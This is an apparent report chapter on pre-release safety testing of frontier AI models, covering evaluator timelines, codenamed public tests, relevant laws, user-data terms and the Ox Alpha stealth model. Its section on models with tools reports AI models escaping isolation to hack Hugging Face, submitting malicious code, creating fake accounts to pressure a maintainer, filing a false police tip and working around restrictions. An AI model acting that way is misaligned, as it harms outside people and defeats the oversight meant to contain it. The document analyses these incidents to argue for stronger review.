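Developers also give some models to outside specialists before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries quote the developers' system cards and the evaluators' reports.

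| Model and launch | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
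| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August, though METR's evaluation took three weeks. The other periods in the table are much shorter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

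These figures may not be typical, since many companies don't disclose a duration. Evaluators may also work for fewer days than their access lasts.

Outside evaluators also often test a different checkpoint from the one the public gets. METR tested "an earlier checkpoint" of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Developers keep training until close to launch, so an early checkpoint may lack the final refusal training or some of the released model's abilities. miclchen warns that the difference could be meaningful.

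An anonymous test makes both problems worse. All these periods end at or near the official launch, but the public can use a codenamed model before then. OpenAI's gpt2-chatbot was on Chatbot Arena two weeks before GPT-4o launched. On that timetable, an evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch starts a week after the public does. If the provider is testing several variants, the evaluator may never see some of them.

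### Bing in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new chatbot on some Bing users in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had already set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider launch (Kevin Roose, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance*).

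Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the India tests. It later confirmed that it had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them afterward.

Users found the fault before Microsoft launched the new Bing. In November 2022, one complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was giving rude and hostile replies. Bing launched in February 2023, and within days it was insulting people and had told the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. It could have done that in November if somebody responsible for the test had been reading the complaints.

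### gpt2-chatbot and the GPT-4o evaluations

The order of events is less clear for GPT-4o. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, tested it before launch. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that they had access to "various snapshots" for several months before deployment. The system card, as miclchen quotes it, dates their work from early March to late June 2024.

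Gpt2-chatbot was on Chatbot Arena by 29 April, about eight weeks after the red teamers began and about eight weeks before they finished. Under the site's policy at the time, this was "preview testing" (LMSYS, 2024). OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. Some of the later red teaming covered the model's new voice mode, which OpenAI had not yet released, so the June end date does not prove that the text version lacked a review. But according to OpenAI's August system card, METR and Apollo Research did their assessments after the text version was public.

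The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet the launch date. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. No published date shows which week it was, but if it was the last one before launch, the public had been talking to gpt2-chatbot before those tests began.

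OpenAI eventually rated GPT-4o a medium risk, which was low enough to deploy under its rules at the time. So the early test probably didn't expose anyone to catastrophic danger. But OpenAI may not have known that when the test began, and a later review can't protect people who have already used the model.

### When the model has tools

A chatbot's bad answer reaches the user who asked the question, but a model that can run commands or use the internet can also affect people who have never heard of the test.

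In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, during a test of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research network, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports.

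Two reports from October 2026 describe similar problems at other organisations. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that during a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

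Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* covers a wider set of cases, in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

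None of these were anonymous public tests, and the two hacking incidents involved models without their normal protections. A public test would usually have more safeguards. But even the specialists running these tests lost track of what their models were doing. On a gateway, thousands of strangers connect an unreleased model to their own files, accounts and company networks. Users may have agreed to try an experimental model, but the customers whose records are in their databases and the maintainers who receive the model's code have not.

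### A graded review

A provider can't spend a month reviewing every variant, and it doesn't need to. Five precautions make sense for any test with outside users, but the effort put into each should depend on what has changed and what the model can do.

The review should start with dangerous-capability tests on the checkpoint that the public will use, or on one shown to be more capable. Evaluators check, for example, whether the model could help someone with basic training through the stages of making a biological weapon. For such tests, OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do, and gives it the best tools available. If the results exceed a threshold set in advance, the company investigates further and prepares stronger safeguards. It treats each result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may find better ways to elicit it.

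A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can carry over to a weaker model. If a large model can't help a novice build a weapon, a smaller one from the same family almost certainly can't either. The tested model must be stronger at the relevant tasks, because a model may be better at conversation but worse at chemistry. Results about safeguards don't carry over in this way, because a checkpoint saved just before refusal training may have the same knowledge as the released model but refuse no requests.

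For that reason, the provider should attach the safeguards it intends to use at release and try to break them on this checkpoint. OpenAI describes three ways of keeping a dangerous ability from malicious users: the model refuses, monitoring catches people who get past the refusals, or only trusted people have access. An arena rules out restricted access because anyone can visit. It also weakens monitoring, because the provider usually sees one customer, the arena, instead of thousands of separate users. The provider can't easily notice that the same person has asked forty related questions, or ban that person. Unless the platform passes on some identifier for each user, the provider has to rely almost entirely on refusals and filters.

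Providers have a reason to loosen a model's safeguards during the test, because refusals tend to lose votes. But if the model answers requests that it will refuse after launch, the test is unsafe and its score doesn't accurately reflect the released model.

Behaviour tests come next, and they should include simulated users in distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 150 such people in its first week. The share among visitors to a voting site may be lower, but a visitor without an account is harder to help afterwards. In a useful test, a simulated user gradually reveals the problem over a long conversation, and clinicians judge the replies. Long conversations matter because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards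 can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Reviewers can use the same tests to check for flattery and encouragement of delusions.

The provider should start with tools and internet access switched off and add them one at a time. An arena can run an agent on a disposable computer with access to a short list of websites, but a gateway can't, because the user's own software carries out the model's commands. Even if the provider disables the standard interface for tools, users can write software that acts on the model's ordinary text output. A provider that isn't ready for its model to have tools should therefore choose a venue other than a gateway.

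Finally, one named person needs the authority to stop the test without asking permission. According to Constantin, after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI built monitoring that reads every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, using about 20% extra computing. Such an alert is of little use if the only people who can act on it don't meet until days later. Stopping is easy in practice, since Arena lets a provider withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Being willing to stop is harder, so the person in charge shouldn't be the one whose launch depends on the score, and should write down beforehand what would end the test.

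| | Change of tone | New frontier model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Parent model's results, plus a quick automated check | Full tests, with outside evaluators finished first | Full tests with the tools it will have |
| Safeguards | Confirm that the existing ones still work | Attack them on this checkpoint | Also monitor its actions |
| Behaviour | Full tests | Full tests | Also test for unauthorised actions and false reports of success |
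| Tools and internet | No more than the current model has | Off at first | Isolated computer, short list of sites, human approval for anything irreversible |
| Who can stop it | Someone on call outside the product team | A senior safety lead | The same, with a switch that cuts off tools at once |

A change to a model's tone gets full behaviour tests even when it adds no dangerous capability. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a modest change to an existing model, and its fault was that the model flattered users. A review based only on capability would have approved it.

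A new frontier model needs the opposite emphasis, since nobody yet knows what it can do. For example, on 18 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A codenamed public test that summer would have given anyone with a browser access to these capabilities.

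An agent built on an already released model may need less review of weapons risks, but much more of how it responds to obstacles. Anthropic found that in most of its October cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Does early exposure make models safer?

Developers have long argued that public use helps make models safer. OpenAI (2023) credited "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps and learning from each one, with improving its safety work. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* makes a similar case for launching products in open beta to "experiment, iterate and hear your feedback". Laboratory testers are few, share assumptions and write prompts that look like tests, while members of the public write in dozens of languages, misspell words, bring unusual tasks and express real moods.

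Having more conversations also helps reveal rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has about a one in ten chance of showing up in 1,000 laboratory conversations, but should appear about ten times in 100,000 public ones. The provider still has to recognise it, though. In the Bing test, users in India reported the problem about three months before launch, and Microsoft launched with it anyway.

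The argument is also much weaker for dangerous abilities than for everyday faults. Most people never ask for help with a weapon or a break-in, and someone who asks and gets it won't press thumbs-down. Specialists testing an unrestricted version of the model will learn more about these abilities in a short time than a provider could from a very large number of ordinary votes.

One anonymous answer adds little danger if the model has its normal safeguards, no tools and roughly the abilities of models already on sale. At least one of the two models in every Arena battle is already public, and a visitor with bad intentions could use that one. Critics object that the public bears a risk nobody has reviewed, but they can overstate that risk. Requiring 20 business days of outside testing for a change that only makes a model's greeting friendlier would delay useful fixes and protect hardly anyone.

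But this defence depends on the provider knowing roughly what its model can do, and OpenAI's misjudgement before the Hugging Face incident shows that even a leading developer can be wrong about that. A hurried provider is tempted to postpone the tests that would correct such a mistake. Those tests don't need members of the public, so the provider loses no feedback by running them first. It can then use the public test to look for problems that only the public can find, such as a joke that offends in Hindi or a refusal that makes no sense to a nurse.

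## Which laws apply before a model is released

Laws for the most powerful AI models mostly start to apply when a developer deploys a model or puts it on the market, and each law defines that moment differently. Suppose a large American developer that earns several billion dollars a year shows a new frontier checkpoint to 50,000 arena users for two weeks under a codename. The developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model, and visitors can reach the arena from California, New York and the European Union.

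### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety, and notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would exceed the threshold after about 83 trillion tokens. Many smaller codenamed models must fall below it.

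Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It doesn't limit how many people may have that access or for how long, and it doesn't require them to be experts.

If the arena test is an evaluation, the exclusion means that the developer's transparency report isn't due until launch. A developer must publish this report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

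The provider in the example has a good argument that it is. It collects votes, receives a score in private and takes the model down afterwards. The definition concerns the developer's purpose in giving access, even if visitors come for free help with their work.

The argument is weaker in other venues. On a gateway, people may build software on a free model for weeks, and the provider may want publicity as much as data. In an A/B test, users believe they are using the ordinary product, and the provider is serving them as well as measuring them. The word "primary" would require someone to weigh these purposes against each other. A written test plan with an end date would help the provider's case, while internal emails about a launch campaign would hurt it.

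Some duties apply whether or not the model counts as deployed. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that promises a risk assessment before any "external deployment" may be legally bound to do one before an anonymous test. Large developers also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

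Such incidents are rare by definition. They include a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model encouraging one user's delusions would not normally qualify.

SB 53 also leaves a gap between deployment and internal use. Developers must publish reports on models they deploy and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A public test that counts as evaluation falls into neither category, so 50,000 members of the public can use a model that neither the reports nor the summaries cover.

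New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, including the exclusion for developing or evaluating a model. It also requires the transparency report at the same point as California does. A provider that runs the example test in January can therefore make the same argument in both states.

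New York is stricter about incidents. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. Because this duty covers development, a developer can't avoid it by calling a public test an evaluation. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but includes no information on whether a particular checkpoint is safe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

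Both states put these duties on the company that trained the model, not on an arena or gateway that only hosts other companies' models.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. This applies "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free public test can still trigger these duties.

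Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. A public test may itself put the model on the market, in which case the exclusion would not apply. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

That sentence may not settle the question, because the Act defines real-world testing narrowly, as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, partly to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An arena test measures which answers people prefer. The provider could argue that this is ordinary testing before marketing and that the exclusion still covers it.

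Article 60 sets the procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider submits a plan to a national authority for approval, registers the test and normally finishes within six months. The provider must also ensure that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. Article 61 requires informed consent, and participants must receive contact details for the provider or its legal representative, which a provider could hardly supply in an anonymous test. The procedure also doesn't fit a general chatbot on a voting site. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but not to ordinary chatbots.

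The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through a programming interface and building it into a chatbot that people use on a website. A stealth listing open to European customers closely matches the first example, and an arena resembles the second. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a provider that ignored them would take a considerable risk. The example test probably counts as placing the model on the market, though a court could disagree.

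The provider would then have to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. For such a model, the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, which can include a single death. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the deadline may pass long before any public test.

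Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they place it on the market. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days (three weeks) later. In the example, the full report could therefore arrive a week after the test had ended. The AI Office receives the report in confidence, so voters need not learn from it who made the model.

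Under the guidelines, later versions that a provider develops from the same large training run generally count as the same model. A friendlier variant of a marketed model is therefore already on the market, and the provider can't easily call its test pre-market research. The provider may also have to update its existing report if the change undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

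The company that made the model must meet the duties that apply to models. The arena may separately count as the provider of an AI system, since it builds models into a website under its own name. It would then have to make clear to visitors that they are dealing with AI. The simplest way for the company to avoid these questions is to have the arena withhold the model from visitors in the EU.

### Federal agreements in the United States

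No federal rule requires the developer to have its model tested before showing it to the public. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using its model-testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval.

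The order doesn't define those partners, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, but they surely don't include 50,000 anonymous visitors. A developer that joined the scheme but put a covered model on an arena first would defeat the scheme's purpose, because strangers would get the model before the hospitals and banks that the order is meant to help protect. But the developer could also decline to join. Since the tests concern hacking, a model could fall below the threshold and still be dangerous in biology.

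Outsiders can't find out how the scheme treats public tests. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

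Separate agreements cover testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They date from 5 May 2026 and provide for evaluation before public release and after deployment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. "Public release" could reasonably include an arena test, or it could mean only the official launch.

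The center has little capacity to insist on this. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November it had a new name, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a further accord. Each company promises internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". An auditor could usefully check whether a company's controls cover codenamed tests, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a test that the controls don't cover.

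### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, public chatbots need clearance before they open. The measures exclude companies that develop the technology without offering it to the mainland public, but they have no general exception for public tests, even if the model is tested under a codename.

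The measures don't apply to the test if the arena in the example doesn't serve the mainland. The same would be true for a Chinese company that tests a model only on a foreign platform. If people in the mainland can use the platform, it is arguable whether the measures apply, and the authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. A test on a Chinese voting site would clearly need clearance first. Whoever provides the service is responsible, including anyone who provides it through a programming interface, so both the developer and the site could be responsible.

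Testing abroad may therefore let a Chinese developer collect public feedback before getting clearance at home. That could be one reason for listings such as Hunter Alpha, but a wish to win foreign customers would explain them just as well.

| | Does the example test count as release? | Due before the test | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | No public report, but the developer must follow its own framework | Developer |
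| New York, from January 2027 | Probably not | The same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | Developer |
| European Union | Probably, but arguable | Model documentation and, for signatories of the code, a report to the AI Office | Developer for the model, perhaps the arena for its site |
| United States, federal | Depends on unpublished or voluntary terms | Nothing binding | Developer, if it has signed up |
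| China | No, if the site doesn't serve the mainland | Nothing, or full clearance on a Chinese site | Whoever provides the service |

### How wide a testing exemption should be

The California and New York laws need some exemption for testing, because a large developer's transparency report has to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If giving a checkpoint to an outside evaluator such as METR counted as deployment, the report would be due before METR had started work. That would give developers a reason to avoid outside evaluators, which would make models less safe.

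There are also arguments for exempting public tests. A provider that tries ten variants might have to publish several reports on models that nobody will use again. Publishing a report shortly before a codename appears would help voters guess who made the model. These laws are also meant to prevent catastrophes, and many codenamed models can do little that a model already on sale can't.

But the exemption applies equally to a few specialists under contract and to 50,000 anonymous visitors. The developer knows who the specialists are, can limit what they do with the model and can hold them to secrecy. It knows almost nothing about the visitors. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a dangerous ability to hurt others. Even if specialists were as likely to do so as anyone else, the chance that a group of 20 would include such a person is about 0.02%, compared with about 39% for 50,000 visitors.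 A launch to 50 million people would reach about 500 such people, so the test is much less risky than a launch. But if the model has new and dangerous abilities, a 39% chance is far too high for the test to go ahead without review.

A narrower exemption would still apply in full to testing by evaluators whom the developer knows by name and has under contract. For a test open to the public, the developer would file a confidential notice with the state before the test begins. The notice would give the model's codename, the test dates, a summary of the risk assessment and the name of the person who can stop the test. The developer could wait until launch to publish the public report, so the test would stay blind for voters.

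This would require few new procedures. California's Office of Emergency Services already has to provide a confidential way for developers to submit their assessments of internal use, and the legislature could extend that duty to public tests. Officials might not read every notice before a two-week test ended, but the developer would still have to finish its assessment before the test began, and investigators would have a dated record if something went wrong.

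## What users are told and who receives their data

Hiding the provider's name until the user votes (blinding) is enough to keep the vote fair. But when a model is unreleased, an arena site shows only a codename even after the vote, so the provider stays secret for the whole test and sometimes permanently. If the provider withdraws the model, the user may never learn which company made it and has her prompt.

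Blinding helps the measurement, but secrecy mainly helps the provider, by keeping a weak checkpoint from hurting its reputation and letting it choose when to announce the model. On a gateway, where nobody votes, secrecy can also help the measurement, because programmers form their opinions of a model over several days and a famous name could bias them from the start. Even so, the provider only needs to hide its name until it has collected those opinions, and it doesn't need to hide how long it will keep the programmers' code or in which country.

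### What stealth users agree to

Anyone who uses a stealth model accepts OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), which the company last updated on 14 September. Users get free access, and in return OpenRouter may collect their prompts and the model's answers and share them with the model's provider. The provider may ask to remain anonymous.

The agreement lets the provider train on the content only if the model's listing announces it. In that case, the provider receives full logs and may use them only to train, evaluate and improve that model. Either way, the agreement doesn't limit how long the provider may keep the data. OpenRouter's own licence to the content is perpetual and irrevocable, so users can't withdraw it if they later learn the provider's name and regret taking part.

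OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a hashed identifier, a code that stays the same across requests, and forbids providers from identifying the user. This protects privacy and lets the provider notice a series of suspicious requests from one user, which it usually can't do in an arena. But the code doesn't hide names, passwords or company details in the content.

The agreement makes users responsible for much of what could go wrong. They must guarantee that they have every permission needed to share what they submit, and they may not submit health or financial information. A person typing into a chat box can follow these rules, but someone who points a coding agent at a project folder may break them without noticing, because the agent may open a customer database and send part of it to the model.

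OpenRouter or the provider can also remove the model at any time without notice. Users may not publicly share "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model. The agreement doesn't define "confidential". A user's own test scores probably don't qualify, but a cautious company might still not publish them. Providers are unlikely to object to good scores, so the clause mainly discourages people from publishing bad ones. It has no exception for reports of dangerous behaviour.

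### How Arena and ChatGPT compare

Arena warns visitors that it passes their conversations to AI companies and may publish them. It also asks visitors not to enter personal information, and its software removes personal details before the companies get the conversations. Visitors mostly type or paste short texts, so they usually risk less than someone who has connected a whole codebase.

ChatGPT's users know which company has their conversations. On consumer plans, OpenAI may train on those conversations unless the user turns this off in the settings. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and tells users that they are giving feedback on a new version, which is fair notice of a blinded test. An ordinary A/B test gives no such notice, so users don't know they are in an experiment. People using a stealth model know they are in one, but they don't know who has their data.

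OpenAI also offers API customers free services in exchange for data, on clearer terms. Customers know throughout that OpenAI is the recipient. Sharing is off by default, and an account owner can turn it on for selected projects and off again later. In return, OpenAI offers up to seven free evaluation runs a week.

### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. The same day, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, offered it free for a week with almost no usage limits and said its unnamed provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day. The model accepted text, images and video, up to about a million tokens at once. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive", according to Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026).

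Users could find three different accounts of what would happen to their data. OpenRouter told them in its listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them, and that the stealth terms governed everything else. The 6 July version of those terms allowed training on user content, as the French site Le Recul pointed out in *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs*. OpenCode advertised zero retention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

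All three could have been accurate. The listing may have overridden the general terms, and the provider may have kept what came through OpenRouter while deleting what came through OpenCode. But users had no way to check, and they couldn't read the privacy policy of a company they couldn't identify. A popular French video said the model kept no data at all. Le Recul thinks the video's maker had read "not used for training" as "not kept", but the maker may have seen OpenCode's promise instead. The September version of the stealth terms removes one of the conflicts by allowing training only where the listing announces it.

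The first test scores were misleading too. The developer Ben Davis ran Ox Alpha on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and it scored above 80%. On the same tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. Davis warned that ten tasks were too few. If each task counts once, eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 49% and 94%, a range that includes both rivals' scores. When Davis ran the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be Sol's middle setting, SiliconANGLE reported.

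By 25 August the model had processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, roughly twice as many as the next most popular model in the same seven-day window. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) notes that this figure doesn't measure users, requests or successful tasks. A coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens of context at each of 50 steps uses 5 million tokens on one job, and people are less careful with free tokens. The total is better evidence of how much material the provider received than of the model's quality.

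### Identifying the maker

While developers were using the model, others tried to find out who had built it. The most useful clue was the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Each laboratory tends to have its own and keep it for years, and programming interfaces normally report token counts. An investigator sends the anonymous model awkward texts, such as rare words or Chinese sentences, and runs the same texts through the tokenizers that laboratories have published. If a passage adds 152 tokens to the anonymous model's count, and one laboratory's tokenizer also gives 152 while the others give 130 or 141, the model probably comes from that laboratory.

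The blogger davedean used this method in February on Pony Alpha, an earlier stealth model. In *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), he warned that the method identifies a family of tokenizers, not a particular model.

A developer known as unclecode tested Ox Alpha with a tool he built, which sends nine probes to a model and compares the responses with those of known models. Six of the nine matched GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had launched on 14 August. This result is more convincing than six out of nine sounds because the matches included all four tokenizer counts, and no other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those. Some of the remaining probes could have failed because of the gateway rather than the model. But unclecode wrote that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity."

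Gateways disguise their stealth models. When OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model in 2025, OpenRouter's staff had about 24 hours to remove clues to its origin, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). They changed the format of error messages and the identifiers attached to each answer, because OpenAI's identifiers start with a recognisable prefix. They expected skilled users to recognise the tokenizer anyway, and only wanted to keep the secret long enough for a two-week trial.

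Newer methods need even less evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, without the owner's help. An investigator can ask for a single word many times and compare how often each word comes back. But an unreleased model has no public fingerprint to match, so at first the best result is usually a closely related model.

Not everyone accepted the evidence on Ox Alpha. Some testers suspected Xiaomi, and one reading of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft. On the evening of 26 August, Z.ai announced that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The fingerprint had matched a different model in the same Z.ai family.

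Competing laboratories employ people who can do this kind of detective work, so secrecy is a weak defence against them. It is much more effective at keeping ordinary users uninformed, because they lack the tools and the time to investigate.

Z.ai said it wanted broad and professional feedback, according to Eastmoney's *智谱：GLM-5.3-Flash跑在国产芯片上* (2026). It was also testing its hardware. Chinese-made chips handled every request, and Z.ai had never put a cluster of them under such heavy traffic before. Its shares closed about 12% higher the next day.

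### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research helped modernise China's armed forces. The list restricts exports to a company but not purchases from it, so Americans may generally use a Z.ai model. But if an American programmer includes her employer's private source code in a prompt, the government could regard that as exporting software to a listed company without a licence. Open-source code that anyone can download is mostly exempt.

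Lawyers could dispute whether a prompt counts as an export and which company ran the servers. Not knowing the recipient would be only a partial defence, because American export law allows civil penalties even for unintentional violations. A programmer who had read that Ox Alpha was probably Microsoft's would have seen no problem.

OpenRouter's current agreement makes this harder for users. They promise not to submit information if the law limits its distribution. Whether the law limits the distribution of private source code may depend on who receives it, and the same agreement lets the recipient stay hidden.

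### What else users lose

Named models usually come with a model card and a maker whose record people can look up, but Ox Alpha had only a short description and no history. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launch because of cybersecurity risk. For about six of those days, the public was using a closely related model under the codename Ox Alpha. The two decisions may be consistent, since a company can monitor a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights. Still, a firm's security staff would have wanted to know about the maker's concerns over GLM-5.3 before letting Ox Alpha read their code.

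Users also don't know which company to complain to. OpenRouter told Ox Alpha's users that it was not the model's developer, owner or provider. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, OpenRouter takes no responsibility for what model companies do with users' data and refers users to those companies' terms. Users can't look up those terms if the company is unnamed. OpenRouter knows who the provider is and could pass on reports of harm, but the stealth agreement doesn't set up a channel for those reports or a deadline for replying.

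Finally, users can't choose which company to trust with their data. In September, users found that ZCode, Z.ai's coding tool, was packaging code from their computers and trying to upload it (Li, *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap*, 2026). Z.ai published the tool's source code and began preparing a zero-retention option for its model service. It later announced that it had removed the upload functions (TechNode, *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy*, 2026). A programmer who reads such news can normally decide whether to keep using the company's products, but one who tried Ox Alpha in August and missed the announcement that it was Z.ai's model doesn't know that Z.ai has her code. None of this is evidence that Z.ai misused anything from the Ox Alpha test.

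### Is a product test an experiment on people?

In the United States, federal rules on human subjects cover research that the government funds or conducts, and define research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A company that spends its own money to choose between two variants is not covered, while university researchers usually are. When Fang and colleagues studied loneliness among 981 chatbot users in 2025, they recruited people who agreed to take part, and an ethics board approved the study. A provider could run much the same comparison for four weeks as an A/B test and rely on its terms of service.

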